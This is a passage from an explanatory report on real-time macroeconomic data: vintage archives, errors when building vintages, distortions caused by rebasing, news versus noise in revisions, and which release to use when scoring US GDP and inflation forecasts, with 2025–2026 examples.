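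The data archive of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, covers the widest range of economies. McKenzie (2006), in *Undertaking Revisions and Real-Time Data Analysis using the OECD Main Economic Indicators*, describes 21 variables for the member countries, the euro area and five large non-members. The archive leaves out interest rates, share prices and business surveys because agencies do not revise them, so researchers have to get those from another source. The database is now called *Short-term Economic Statistics Revisions*.

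For earlier years, the Dallas Fed's *Real-time historical dataset for the OECD* supplies quarterly vintages of 13 variables for 26 countries, taken from printed issues. Issues usually printed only the last eight to ten quarters, so researchers normally extend a vintage backward with growth rates from earlier issues. The older part of an extended vintage is therefore a reconstruction.

| Archive | First vintage | Spacing of vintages | Latest known state |
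|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Data Set (Philadelphia Fed) | November 1965 | Quarterly; also monthly for many series | Monthly updates |
| ALFRED (St. Louis Fed) | Differs by series | Every date on which a value changed | In service, 20 years old in 2026 |
| FRED-MD (St. Louis Fed) | August 1999 | Monthly | Files through June 2026 |
| Euro Area Real-Time Database (ECB) | January 2001; 1999 for 38 variables | One per monetary policy meeting | Updated October 29, 2025 |
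| OECD revisions database | February 1999 | Monthly | Data through 2025 in an aggregator's copy |
| OECD historical dataset (Dallas Fed) | First quarter of 1962 | Quarterly | Ends with the fourth quarter of 1998 |

### From an archive to a vintage

The central operation is to find the value of an observation as of a given date. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, sets out the rule precisely in a proposal for a forecasting model that uses revisions as inputs. Ahmed has so far run the software only on synthetic data, but the rule does not depend on the model. Suppose an archive holds several records for period t. Record k has a value x, a first day s on which that value was current, and a last day u. The as-of value on forecast origin o is then

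$$y(t,o)=x_k\quad\text{where}\quad s_k\le o\le u_k$$

If no record satisfies the condition, the forecaster had no figure for that period and the cell stays empty. In an example from the St. Louis Fed's *ALFRED*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the January 1990 unemployment rate at 5.3 percent on February 2, 1990, and revised it to 5.4 percent on March 8, 1996. The as-of value for any date in between is 5.3 percent.

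A researcher can then build each vintage as follows.

1. Choose the forecast origin and a time of day. ALFRED's records carry dates without hours, so on March 8, 1996, the formula gives 5.4 even for someone who finished a forecast before the announcement. Ahmed treats every forecast as made at the end of the day, and suggests repeating the test with a delay of one business day to see whether same-day releases affect the result.
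2. Retrieve every series as of that one date, including the series that agencies never revise. This reproduces the ragged edge. In the FRED interface the user has to set the date explicitly, because, as the St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Periods* explains, the default is today. Anyone who forgets gets latest-available data.
3. Calculate growth rates, differences and averages inside the vintage. Both levels in a growth rate must come from the same date's file.
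4. Record which series existed on that date, with their definitions, units and base years. Leave gaps empty for now, since filling them is a modeling decision.
5. Save the raw files with the date of the download, because archives themselves change.

Step 2 also rules out the common shortcut of treating a series made up of each observation's first release as real-time data. In the invented table of quarterly growth rates in the first section, a forecaster in November had 1.5, 1.2 and 3.0 percent for the first three quarters. The first releases were 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0 percent, but the first two had been revised by November. Swanson, in *Forecasting Using First-Available Versus Fully Revised Economic Time-Series Data*, published first-reported figures for nine variables over 1960–1993 and preferred them to revised data for real-time forecasting, but considered true real-time data better still.

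### Errors that survive a careful download

The earliest value in an archive may not be the first one the agency published. The St. Louis Fed's OECD listings in ALFRED include a monthly series for Europe with observations from January 1991 but release dates only from July 2018. Its earliest archived value for 1991 dates from 27 years after the period it describes, and a test with a forecast origin in 2010 cannot use the series. Ahmed's software labels such values "first archived" until somebody has checked the coverage. A quick check is to look for a long run of observations with the same first release date, which usually means that the archive loaded the whole history at once.

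Series also enter and leave a panel. In June 2016 the Institute for Supply Management asked FRED to remove its surveys of purchasing managers, and FRED-MD lost seven series. A researcher who looks up today's list of series in the 2010 vintage will therefore leave out surveys that forecasters followed closely in 2010. Past vintages can change too. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD*, in April 2024 the bank deleted a share price index for industrial companies from every past vintage. In March 2017 it had also altered the four files from November 2016 to February 2017. Two people who download the same vintage in different years can therefore get different data.

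A series can keep its name while its definition changes. In the Philadelphia archive, "real output" means gross national product in vintages before 1992 and GDP afterward, because BEA changed its headline measure. Croushore and Stark warn that the difference between the two tends to keep the same sign. The ECB's GDP series switches from constant prices to chain indices in November 2005, and the switch looks like a revision. In April 2026, the OECD added Bulgaria to its quarterly accounts for the euro area for the entire period, according to its running log of data notices, *Temporary Unavailability of TiVA Data on 16 June 2026* (2026). A researcher who divides a level published after that change by one published before it compares 21 countries with 20.

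Seasonally adjusted figures downloaded today partly reflect data from later years. Using the adjusted series from the vintage available at each forecast origin avoids this. If the archive holds only unadjusted data, the researcher has to repeat the adjustment at each origin, using only data published by then. Archives can also include unadjusted series by mistake. FRED-MD did so with initial claims for unemployment benefits until August 2015 and with two consumer price series until April 2017. A test that spans those dates will include series whose seasonal pattern suddenly disappears.

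Typing errors are rarer, but they can be large. In several vintages from 1996 and 1997, the Philadelphia archive gave business investment for the third quarter of 1987 as 533.8 instead of 553.8, which created a false fall of 3.6 percent. The bank corrected the error in March 2003. Croushore and Stark looked for such errors by plotting growth rates and, for older vintages, by checking that the components of output added up to the total.

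### Growth rates that cross a change of base year

When BEA moves the base year of real GDP (also called the reference year) forward, prices are usually higher, so the same output has a larger value in dollars. Suppose output was 100 a year ago and is 102 now, both in old-base prices, and the rebasing raises all levels by 10 percent. The new vintage shows 110 and 112.2, and growth is still 2 percent. But if the researcher takes this year's level from the new vintage and last year's from the old one, the calculation is

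$$\frac{102\times1.10}{100}-1=0.122$$

or 12.2 percent. More generally, if g is true growth and the rebasing multiplies levels by k, the mixed rate is k(1+g) − 1, and the error is (1+g)(k − 1).

A price index moves in the opposite direction. Agencies set it to 100 in the reference year, so choosing a later year with higher prices lowers every level. If prices rose by 10 percent between the two reference years, true inflation of 2 percent is calculated as 1.02/1.10 − 1, or −7.3 percent.

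The error is easy to miss in year-over-year growth because the result can look like a boom or a slump. It lasts four quarters in a quarterly series, or twelve months in a monthly one, until both levels come from the new base. In annualized quarterly growth, the same error would give about 49 percent for a single quarter, which most people would notice.

The mistake is especially easy to make with ALFRED's download option "Observations, Initial Release Only", which puts the first published value for every period in one column (St. Louis Fed, *Download Data Help*). For real GDP, that column jumps whenever the reference year changes. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* of first, second and third releases avoid the problem by giving growth rates for any variable with a trend.

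Rebasing has sometimes changed real growth rates as well as levels. Until 1996 BEA weighted the components of output by their prices in a fixed base year, and moving that year changed measured growth, often by a lot in the distant past. BEA then switched to chain weighting, which updates the weights continually, and Croushore and Stark note that a change of base year no longer affects real growth. Largely because of the switch, average growth in business investment from late 1989 to late 1994 fell from 5.7 percent a year in the 1995 vintage to 2.7 percent in the 1999 vintage. A researcher should keep these revisions to growth, since they changed what forecasters saw, and remove only the jumps caused by mixing units.

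### Eight models of US inflation

Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, used ALFRED to test whether machine learning forecasts inflation better than older methods when both have only real-time data. They forecast the 12-month change in the US consumer price index (CPI) at horizons of 3, 6 and 12 months, re-estimating every model each month. Their data run from January 2000 to mid-2026, giving 208, 206 and 204 forecasts at the three horizons. They scored all the forecasts against latest-available CPI inflation.

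Four of the models are traditional. The first two are a random walk and an AR(1), which predicts inflation from its current value alone. The third, a Phillips curve, adds the gap between unemployment and its five-year average. The fourth, ADL-OLS, is an ordinary linear regression on nine predictors, including payrolls, GDP growth and inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure.

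The four machine learning models use the same nine predictors. Random forest averages 200 decision trees. Gradient boosting adds small trees that each correct the errors of those before it. Elastic net is a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients toward zero. Support vector regression fits a curve and ignores small errors. The table gives the RMSFE in percentage points, with real-time data first and revised data second.

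| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 2.14 / 2.14 |
| AR(1) | 0.83 / 0.83 | 1.38 / 1.38 | 2.01 / 2.01 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.40 / 1.41 | 1.94 / 1.94 |
| ADL-OLS | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.73 / 1.43 | 2.17 / 1.78 |
| Random forest | 0.92 / 0.90 | 1.28 / 1.31 | 1.91 / 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 1.30 / 1.45 |
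| Elastic net | 0.91 / 0.85 | 1.49 / 1.39 | 2.00 / 1.77 |
| Support vector regression | 1.12 / 1.05 | 1.42 / 1.35 | 1.68 / 1.67 |

Most of the differences between a model's real-time and revised-data errors are small. Agyekum and Obese found none that was both statistically significant and credible, after setting aside one result they attribute to a numerical failure. Gradient boosting did better in real time at the two longer horizons. The main exception is the linear regression on nine predictors, whose 12-month error was 22 percent larger in real time. With only about 200 overlapping forecasts, a test could easily fail to detect a difference of that size.

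Switching from real-time to revised data changed the models' use of their predictors much more than it changed their accuracy. Agyekum and Obese measured this for the random forest at the three-month horizon with SHAP values, which divide a forecast among the predictors. A predictor's SHAP value is the average change in the forecast from adding that predictor's value, taken over every order in which the predictors can be added. The mean absolute SHAP value of PCE inflation rose from 0.039 with real-time data, where it ranked sixth of nine predictors, to 0.778 with revised data, where it ranked first. The mean for current CPI inflation fell from 0.834 to 0.223.

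Agyekum and Obese conclude that the revised-data model's reliance on PCE inflation is largely a product of hindsight. They argue that agencies revise PCE inflation so heavily that a model trained on early figures learns to give it little or no weight. The random forest forecast less accurately than the random walk at this horizon with either early or revised data, so the SHAP values describe a model that few forecasters would choose. The argument also depends on the figures for the size of the PCE revisions, which look wrong.

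### What could produce a 15-point revision

Agyekum and Obese summarize the revisions to growth over a year, measured as the latest-available value minus the first release, in percentage points.

| Series | Mean revision | Standard deviation | Largest absolute revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.354 |
| Payroll employment | −0.034 | 0.401 | 1.025 |
| Real GDP | −1.762 | 4.513 | 15.130 |
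| PCE price index | 1.436 | 3.181 | 11.148 |

The new sources and definitions in a benchmark revision normally change a year's GDP growth by far less than the 15 points that Agyekum and Obese associate with BEA's 2023 benchmark update, and under chain weighting a new reference year does not change growth at all. A 15-point revision would turn an ordinary expansion into a depression, or the reverse. In their own opening example, BEA published GDP growth for the first quarter of 2022 as −1.4, then −1.5, then −1.6 percent.

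Growth rates that mix base years would produce the pattern in the table. They would make first-release GDP growth too high and first-release PCE inflation too low, so the average revision would be negative for GDP growth and positive for PCE inflation. The CPI kept the same base period throughout the sample and payrolls are a count of jobs, so the problem would not arise in either series. Both have small revisions.

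The sizes fit as well. Suppose that a share p of the growth rates is wrong by s points and that the others need no revision. The mean revision then has size ps, and the standard deviation is

$$s\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Solving for the GDP figures gives errors of about 13 points in 13 percent of quarters. The PCE figures imply errors of about 8.5 points in 17 percent of months.

The number of rebasings provides a check on these shares. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* counts eight comprehensive updates of GDP between 1991 and 2023, each with a new reference year. Croushore and Stark place three of them before 2000, which leaves five in the sample. If each distorts growth for a year, about a fifth of the observations should be wrong. The calculated shares of 13 and 17 percent are compatible with a fifth, because the calculation assumes errors of equal size and understates the share when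 sizes differ. Five years of inflation at 2 percent would also raise prices by about 10 percent, which is the same order of magnitude as the errors.

This is an inference from summary statistics. Comparing ALFRED's GDP and PCE levels on either side of each rebasing would confirm or refute it.

Even if the inference is correct, the forecasts may be sound, because Agyekum and Obese describe their real-time inputs in two ways. In one passage they apply the as-of rule at "the first-release date of each observation", which would combine first releases from different base years. In another they evaluate all the predictors as of the day that month's CPI came out. In the second case, both levels used to compute each growth rate would come from the same vintage, and only the revision table would be wrong.

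If the inputs do mix base years, the random forest may have ignored real-time PCE inflation because that series was wrong by many points for a year after each rebasing. The error would also help explain why the linear regression, which uses GDP and PCE data directly, lost the most accuracy in real time, while the accuracy of the three models that use only CPI inflation and unemployment hardly changed. Correct inputs would probably narrow the accuracy gaps further. That would strengthen the finding that revisions matter little for accuracy, but weaken the finding about hindsight in the use of PCE inflation.

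Publication delay is another possible cause of the twenty-fold swing. BEA usually publishes the PCE index for a month about two weeks after the CPI, so on the day of the CPI release, a forecaster's latest PCE inflation figure is one month older than the CPI figure. The revised dataset has no such gap, and Agyekum and Obese give no rule for filling the gap. A predictor that arrives a month late is less useful even if BEA never revises it. Rerunning the random forest on revised data with the latest PCE figure removed would show how much of the swing comes from the delay.

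## How revisions behave and which release to score against

An archive of vintages holds several published values for each past quarter, and an evaluator has to choose one of them as the outcome. On October 29, 2026, BEA put annualized US GDP growth in the third quarter of that year at 3.4 percent. On November 25 it raised the figure to 4.3 percent. A forecast of 3.5 percent is 0.1 point too high when scored against the October figure and 0.8 point too low when scored against the November figure.

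Over a long run of forecasts, the effect of choosing one release or another depends largely on whether the revisions are news or noise.

### News and noise as equations

For a given quarter, let x be the first release, y a later value, and r = y − x the revision. In the news model, the first release is the best forecast of the later value that anyone could make from the information available at the time:

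$$y=x+r,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r,x)=0$$

In the noise model, the first release equals the later value plus a measurement error u that has nothing to do with that value:

$$x=y+u,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(u,y)=0,\qquad r=-u$$

An agency can produce either kind of revision from the same raw data. In an example from Croushore, the surveys behind GDP imply growth of 1.2 percent, employment growth plus recent productivity growth implies 2.5 percent, and national income has grown by 0.8 percent. An agency that publishes the 1.2 percent will later remove sampling error, so its revisions are noise. If an equal weighting of the three has best predicted the revised figure in the past, the agency could instead publish their average, 1.5 percent, and its revisions would be news.

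Each model has its own regression test. The test for news regresses the revision on the first release, and the test for noise regresses it on the later value:

$$r_t=\alpha+\beta x_t+\varepsilon_t\qquad\text{news implies }\alpha=\beta=0$$

$$r_t=\alpha'+\beta' y_t+\varepsilon'_t\qquad\text{noise implies }\alpha'=\beta'=0$$

If the revisions are noise, the slope in the first regression is −Var(u)/Var(x). Suppose true growth has a standard deviation of 3 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The slope is then −1/10, so when a first release is 2 points above average, the agency will on average lower it by 0.2 point. An effect this small is hard to detect in a short sample. If the revisions are news, the slope in the second regression is Var(r)/Var(y), which is positive.

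The data can reject both models at once, for example when the average revision is not zero, which makes both intercepts differ from zero. The noise test also treats the later value as the truth, although the agency may revise it again.

Variability also helps distinguish news from noise, since news makes later values more variable than first releases and noise makes them less variable. Fernandez and Swanson (2017), in *Further Evidence on the Usefulness of Real-Time Datasets for Economic Forecasting*, report that the standard deviation of quarterly US output growth was 0.79 percentage point in first releases and 0.85 point in the values available a quarter later, for vintages from 1965 to 2006. This increase fits news, but pure news should also leave the average revision close to zero. Average growth instead rose from 0.66 to 0.71 percent a quarter, or about 0.2 point at an annual rate.

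### Evidence from the United States and other countries

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) found that revisions to US output were news, according to Croushore's survey. Mankiw, Runkle and Shapiro (1984) had found that revisions to the money supply were noise. Mork (1987) found news only in the last of the regular output estimates, while the earlier ones fitted neither the news model nor the noise model. Patterson and Heravi (1991) classed revisions to most components of UK GDP as noise.

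Faust, Rogers and Wright found in *News and noise in G-7 GDP announcements* (2005) that revisions to US GDP were largely news, whereas forecasters could have predicted revisions in Japan and the United Kingdom in real time. A result about which release to score US forecasts against may therefore not apply to other countries.

Fernandez and Swanson report that a later study by Aruoba (2008) found revisions to most US series to be positively biased and highly predictable. Clements and Galvão (2017), in *Predicting early data revisions to US GDP and the effects of releases*, cite the same study for "some limited predictability". The descriptions may differ partly because Clements and Galvão were discussing GDP, while Fernandez and Swanson were describing most of the series in the study.

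Fernandez and Swanson found early figures for money efficient and those for output and prices inefficient, the reverse of what older studies had found. They also tested efficiency differently, by adding past revisions to a forecasting model and checking whether its out-of-sample errors fell. The older studies mostly ran regressions on the full sample.

Regressions over the whole sample can exaggerate what a forecaster could have known about revisions. For example, a benchmark revision that widens the definition of investment may raise growth in every past quarter, and a regression will then find a bias that nobody could have foreseen. Agencies also react to research on their figures. After economists showed that revisions to US industrial production were predictable, the Federal Reserve changed its procedures and the predictability disappeared.

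Some predictable revisions come from seasonal adjustment. Many agencies update their seasonal factors only once a year, so a careful analyst can foresee part of the change. Croushore considers these revisions too small to matter economically, since they must cancel out over a year. They can still affect an evaluation of quarterly forecasts, because each quarter is scored separately.

A revision can also be news when the agency publishes the first figure but soon become predictable as more data arrive. Clements and Galvão examined analysts' median forecasts of each of BEA's three estimates between 2001 and 2013, made on the Friday before publication. For the second estimate, the analysts' RMSFE was half that of a forecast of no revision, so they foresaw about three-quarters of the mean squared revision. For the third estimate, they did no better than a forecast of no revision. Statistical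 models that used monthly indicators and daily share prices did better than the analysts, who had therefore missed useful information.

Clements and Galvão found that in recessions the first revision was larger and the analysts beat a no-change forecast by more. Dynan and Elmendorf (2001) found that early GDP figures were misleading at turning points, when forecast errors also tend to be large.

### Revisions to US growth in 2025 and 2026

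BEA's *GDP Price Index* page (2026) lists the successive estimates for recent quarters. In the table below, growth is in percent at an annual rate. The last column gives a value published after the three regular estimates.

| Quarter | Advance | Second | Third | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | None | 4.3 ("initial") | 4.4 ("updated") | – |
| 2025, fourth | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 (November 2026) |
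| 2026, first | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 (September 2026) |
| 2026, second | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | – |
| 2026, third | 3.4 | 4.3 | Due December 23 | – |

The 0.2 percent figure comes from the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The two values for the third quarter of 2025 come from BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) and its later update.

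The revisions to these quarters are typical in size, despite the large one in November 2026. The average absolute revision from the advance to the second estimate is 0.5 point over the four quarters with an advance estimate, and from the advance to the third it is just under 0.6 point over three quarters. Both match the long-run averages that BEA published in 2023. The direction also varies: BEA has now lowered its estimate of growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 1.4 to 0.2 percent and raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5 to 2.2 percent.

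That last revision, of 0.7 point between the second and third estimates, is outside the range of −0.6 to 0.6 that Clements and Galvão recorded for this step in 2001–2013. BEA used to publish its annual update in July, but now does so in the fall, at about the same time as the third estimate for the second quarter. That estimate therefore contains a full year's worth of corrections, which probably explains the size of the revision.

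### The effect on measured accuracy

Suppose a forecast f has an RMSFE of 1.5 points against the first release and that revisions are news with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The error against the later value is

$$y-f=(x-f)+r$$

The forecaster made f before the first release, so the revision is unrelated to x − f as well. The two variances add, and the RMSFE against the later value is

$$\sqrt{1.5^2+1.0^2}=\sqrt{3.25}\approx1.8$$

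If revisions are noise, the RMSFE is instead higher against the first release than against a later value. For example, a forecast with an RMSFE of 1.5 against the later value could have one of 1.8 against the first release, because the first release contains measurement error. An evaluator who wants a forecast to look accurate would therefore score it against the first release if revisions are news, and against a later value if they are noise.

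Most series contain some of each. Let N be the variance of the news in the revision and U the variance of the noise it removes. If news and noise are unrelated to each other and to the forecast, then

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{later}}-\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{first}}=N-U$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Equal errors against the two outcomes therefore do not show that revisions are small. Large amounts of news and noise may simply offset each other.

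These formulas fail when the revision is related to the forecast error. In general,

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{later}}=\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{first}}+\overline{r^2}+2\,\overline{r(x-f)}$$

where a bar means an average over all forecasts. At the start of a recession, forecasts are often too high, so x − f is negative. If the agency later lowers its figures, r is negative too, their product is positive, and the later error is larger than the news formula predicts. With a correlation of 0.3 between revision and error, the RMSFE in the example would rise to about 2.0 instead of 1.8.

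Relative measures of accuracy also change. Suppose the mean squared errors of forecasts A and B against the first release are 2.25 and 3.00, so A's is 25 percent lower. News with a variance of 1.0 raises them to 3.25 and 4.00, which shrinks A's advantage to 19 percent even though the absolute gap is still 0.75. A paper that reports only percentage improvements over a benchmark will therefore show smaller gains against later data, even if the revisions favored neither forecast.

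### When a revision changes the ranking

Whether a different outcome can make B beat A depends on how the revision relates to the gap between the two forecasts. For one quarter, A's squared error against the later value is

$$(x+r-A)^2=(x-A)^2+2r(x-A)+r^2$$

The same expansion holds for B. Subtracting one from the other removes r², and the remaining terms in r combine into −2r(A − B). Averaged over all quarters, the difference in mean squared error between A and B changes by

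$$\Delta=-2\,\overline{r(A-B)}$$

when scoring moves from the first release to the later value. The ranking changes only if Δ has the opposite sign to the original difference and is larger in size. The identity is exact in any sample, but it applies only to squared errors. Rankings by absolute error can behave differently.

The average product splits into two parts:

$$\overline{r(A-B)}=\bar r\,(\bar A-\bar B)+\mathrm{Cov}(r,A-B)$$

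Revisions can affect the relative accuracy of two forecasts, A and B, when the revisions tend to go in one direction and one forecast is usually higher than the other. US output growth was about 0.2 point higher, at an annual rate, in Fernandez and Swanson's second vintage than in their first. If A averages 0.5 point more than B, scoring against the later value lowers A's mean squared error relative to B's by 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. For forecasts with an RMSFE of 1.5, that is about 9 percent of the mean squared error, enough to reverse many of the differences that researchers report.

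The covariance matters when one forecast anticipates part of the revision. This cannot happen if revisions are pure news, because the forecasts use only information available before the first release, and that information cannot predict the revision. It also cannot happen if revisions are independent noise. In both cases, revisions can change the size of every error without favoring either forecast, except by chance in a short sample.

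However, a forecast can score well by predicting the agency's early mistakes. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), a nowcasting model for US growth, imitates the methods BEA uses for its advance estimate. If those methods leave a predictable error in the first release, a model that reproduces the error would score well against that release but worse after BEA corrects it. A model of underlying growth would score better after the correction. Both rankings are valid, because the first measures how well the models predict the announcement and the second how well they predict what the economy did.

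### Scoring forecasts for the third quarter of 2026

The revision of November 2026 shows how much one quarter can contribute. *GDPNow Goes Gangbusters* (Chinn, 2026) reports that on September 17 GDPNow put third-quarter growth at 5.1 percent, well above other estimates at the time. On October 28, the day before the advance estimate, the economist Jeremy Horpedahl published two forecasts that combined several others. *Horpedahl Puts U.S. Third-Quarter 2026 GDP Growth Near 3.2%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one was for BEA's first figure and the other for its eventual final figure. In the table, each error is the outcome minus the forecast.

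| Forecast | Growth predicted | Error against 3.4 | Error against 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPNow, September 17 | 5.1 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Horpedahl, first figure | 3.24 | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Horpedahl, final figure | 3.15 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

Horpedahl's forecast of the advance estimate was far closer to it than GDPNow's, but GDPNow's was closer to the second estimate. The revision was 0.9 point and the forecasts differed by 5.1 − 3.24 = 1.86 points, so by the identity, the difference in squared error changed by −2 × 0.9 × 1.86, or about −3.35. In an evaluation of 20 quarters, this one revision would change the difference in mean squared error by 0.17.

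The comparison is unfair to GDPNow, whose figure was almost six weeks older and predated much of the quarter's data. But the same reversal would have occurred with any rival forecast between 1.7 and 3.5 percent, because all of these were closer than 5.1 percent to the advance estimate and further from the second estimate.

The choice of release also affects the measured error of GDPNow's estimate for "core GDP", which consists of consumer spending and private fixed investment. GDPNow's last estimate before the release put core GDP growth at 4.7 percent, according to Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026). BEA first published 4.9 percent and then raised it to 5.8 percent. The error was 0.2 point against the first figure and 1.1 points against the second, so more than four-fifths of the later error came from the revision.

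The revision looks like news because forecasters foresaw only 0.1 point of the 0.9-point change. They had expected the second estimate to be 3.5 percent, according to Silva Santos's *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The analysts in Clements and Galvão's study usually foresaw much more. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that BEA traced much of the increase in investment to revised producer prices for software. BEA also raised its estimate of spending on goods and lowered its estimate for health care after receiving new data on hospitals and nursing homes. President Trump alleged that the change was deliberate and called for an investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). One quarter is not enough to show which model fits US revisions, and BEA will publish another estimate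 on December 23.

### Choosing an outcome

Researchers mostly use one of five rules.

| Outcome | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First release | How well did the forecast predict the announcement? | The figure rests on incomplete data |
| Third estimate | How well did it predict growth once most of the quarter's data were in? | One quarter a year also includes the annual update |
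| Value after a fixed delay | How well did it predict a figure of a given age? | The same delay can capture different estimates |
| Last value before a benchmark revision | How well did it predict growth as agencies then defined it? | Some quarters have had years of revisions and others almost none |
| Latest-available data | How well did it predict what we now think happened? | Definitions have changed, and results depend on the download date |

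The first release suits anyone who trades on announcements or has to explain them, and the Atlanta Fed uses it to measure GDPNow's errors. It is also available soonest, so the evaluation can include the most recent quarters. Evaluators can't score against the first release as usual when an agency skips a release, as BEA did for the third quarter of 2025. They can drop that quarter or use the "initial" estimate of 4.3 percent, but should state which.

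Most of the improvement in BEA's source data comes with the third estimate. Landefeld, Seskin and Fraumeni (2008), cited by Clements and Galvão, found that the share of GDP based on extrapolated trends was 25 percent in the first estimate, 23 percent in the second and 13 percent in the third. The third estimate is also easy to obtain, because it is normally the value in the following quarter's vintage in the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly files.

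A fixed delay treats all periods alike in principle. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) uses one for a recession index, calculating each quarter's value from only the GDP figures available one quarter later. In practice, small differences in release dates can change which estimate the rule selects. A 90-day delay selects the third estimate for the first quarter of 2026, which BEA published 86 days after the quarter ended. The third estimate for the second quarter took 92 days, so the same rule selects the second estimate of 1.5 percent instead of the third of 2.2 percent. The government shutdown had already delayed the estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), and a 90-day rule selects the second estimate there too. A longer delay avoids most of these inconsistencies but shortens the sample. A three-year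 delay leaves the latest 12 quarters without an outcome.

Stark and Croushore used the last value before a benchmark revision in some of their comparisons, which keeps the definitions close to those forecasters had in mind. However, a quarter that ended just after one benchmark revision can receive almost five years of corrections before the next, while a quarter that ended just before a benchmark revision may receive only one correction.

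Latest-available data contain the most information, which makes them attractive for testing whether a model captures how the economy works. But some revisions reflect changes of definition rather than corrections, and a forecaster at the time could not have predicted how statisticians would later define output. Fernandez and Swanson show that output growth for the fourth quarter of 1959 fell from about 1 percent in early vintages to 0.5 percent in later ones, in a few jumps that they attribute to such changes.

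An evaluator who scores other people's forecasts also needs to know which release the forecasters were trying to predict. Michael Clements studied this in a 2019 article, *Do forecasters target first or later releases of national accounts data?* An evaluator often can't tell from the forecasts alone. If revisions average zero and nobody can predict them before the first release, the best forecast of the first release is also the best forecast of the later value. A forecaster would then publish the same number for either target, and scoring against either release would be fair. The forecasts differ only when the forecaster expects a revision, as Horpedahl did. Even then the difference can be small. His two forecasts were 0.09 point apart, a tenth of the revision that followed.

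A researcher who tries all five rules can pick the one that favors a preferred model. Choosing the rule before computing any errors prevents this. Once the vintages are in place, reporting errors against both the first release and one later value takes little work. If the two rankings differ, listing r(A − B) by quarter will show whether the reversal comes from many small revisions or from a single one, such as that for the third quarter of 2026.

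## Choosing the data on which to estimate the model

Even a strict real-time test mixes heavily revised data with first releases. At each forecast origin, the researcher normally estimates the model on the vintage of that date. The figures in it for ten years earlier have been revised many times, but the figure for last quarter is a first release. The old figures make up most of the sample, so the coefficients describe how one heavily revised value follows another, yet the researcher applies them to a first release. Kishor and Koenig (2005), in *VAR Estimation and Forecasting When Data Are Subject to Revision*, compare this mismatch to building a cider press and feeding it oranges.

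Most professional forecasters work this way, so the test measures their usual practice fairly. But it can understate what the same model could have achieved with the data available at the time.

### A first-order autoregression with noisy first releases

Suppose that the later value y of a series, measured from its average, has a variance of 1 and follows

$$y_t=0.8\,y_{t-1}+e_t$$

The variance of y is 1 and must equal 0.64 times itself plus the variance of e, so Var(e) = 0.36. The agency first publishes x = y + u, where u is noise with a variance of 0.25, and replaces it with y one quarter later. The outcome is the revised value for the next quarter.

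In a pseudo out-of-sample test, each forecast is 0.8 times the revised figure. The only error is e, so the RMSFE is √0.36 = 0.60.

A forecaster at the time had only the first release. Estimating on the latest vintage still gives a coefficient of about 0.8, because the agency has already revised every value that serves as a predictor in the sample. The forecast is 0.8x, and its error is e − 0.8u:

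$$\text{RMSFE}=\sqrt{0.36+0.64\times0.25}=\sqrt{0.52}\approx0.72$$

The best coefficient for a first release is the covariance of the outcome with that release, divided by the variance of the release:

$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y_{t+1},x_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_t)}=\frac{0.8}{1.25}=0.64,\qquad \text{RMSFE}=\sqrt{1-0.64\times0.8}=\sqrt{0.488}\approx0.70$$

Noise makes up a fifth of the variance of the first release, so the forecaster should reduce the old coefficient by a fifth, from 0.8 to 0.64. Regressing each first release on the previous one gives 0.64 without this adjustment, because the noise in one release is unrelated to the noise in the next.

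Not knowing the true starting value raises the RMSFE by 0.12, and the better coefficient removes only 0.02 of that increase. The forecaster can remove more by also using the previous quarter's revised value, which is already available. This value predicts the current quarter's value with an error variance of 0.36, while the first release measures it with an error variance of 0.25. The best estimate of the current value therefore gives the first release a weight of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.25) = 0.59 and the prediction a weight of 0.41. Multiplying this estimate by 0.8 gives a forecast with an RMSFE of 0.67.

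For any coefficient φ and noise variance n, with the variance of y still at 1, correcting the coefficient lowers the mean squared error by

$$\frac{\varphi^2n^2}{1+n}$$

Halving the noise in the example cuts this gain by almost three-quarters. Lowering φ from 0.8 to 0.3, which is closer to the persistence of output growth, cuts it by 86 percent. If revisions are pure news, the best coefficient for a first release is still 0.8 and needs no correction. Clements and Galvão (2019) say in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* that this last result holds only for models with one lag.

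### Estimating on the values that stood at each past origin

Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting*, proposed a remedy they call real-time-vintage estimation. For each quarter in the estimation sample, the researcher takes the predictors from the vintage a forecaster would have used to predict that quarter and pairs them with the first release for the quarter. The researcher then runs the regression on all the pairs and applies the coefficients to the predictors in today's vintage.

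The next table does this for the invented growth rates from the first section, using one lag and standing in February.

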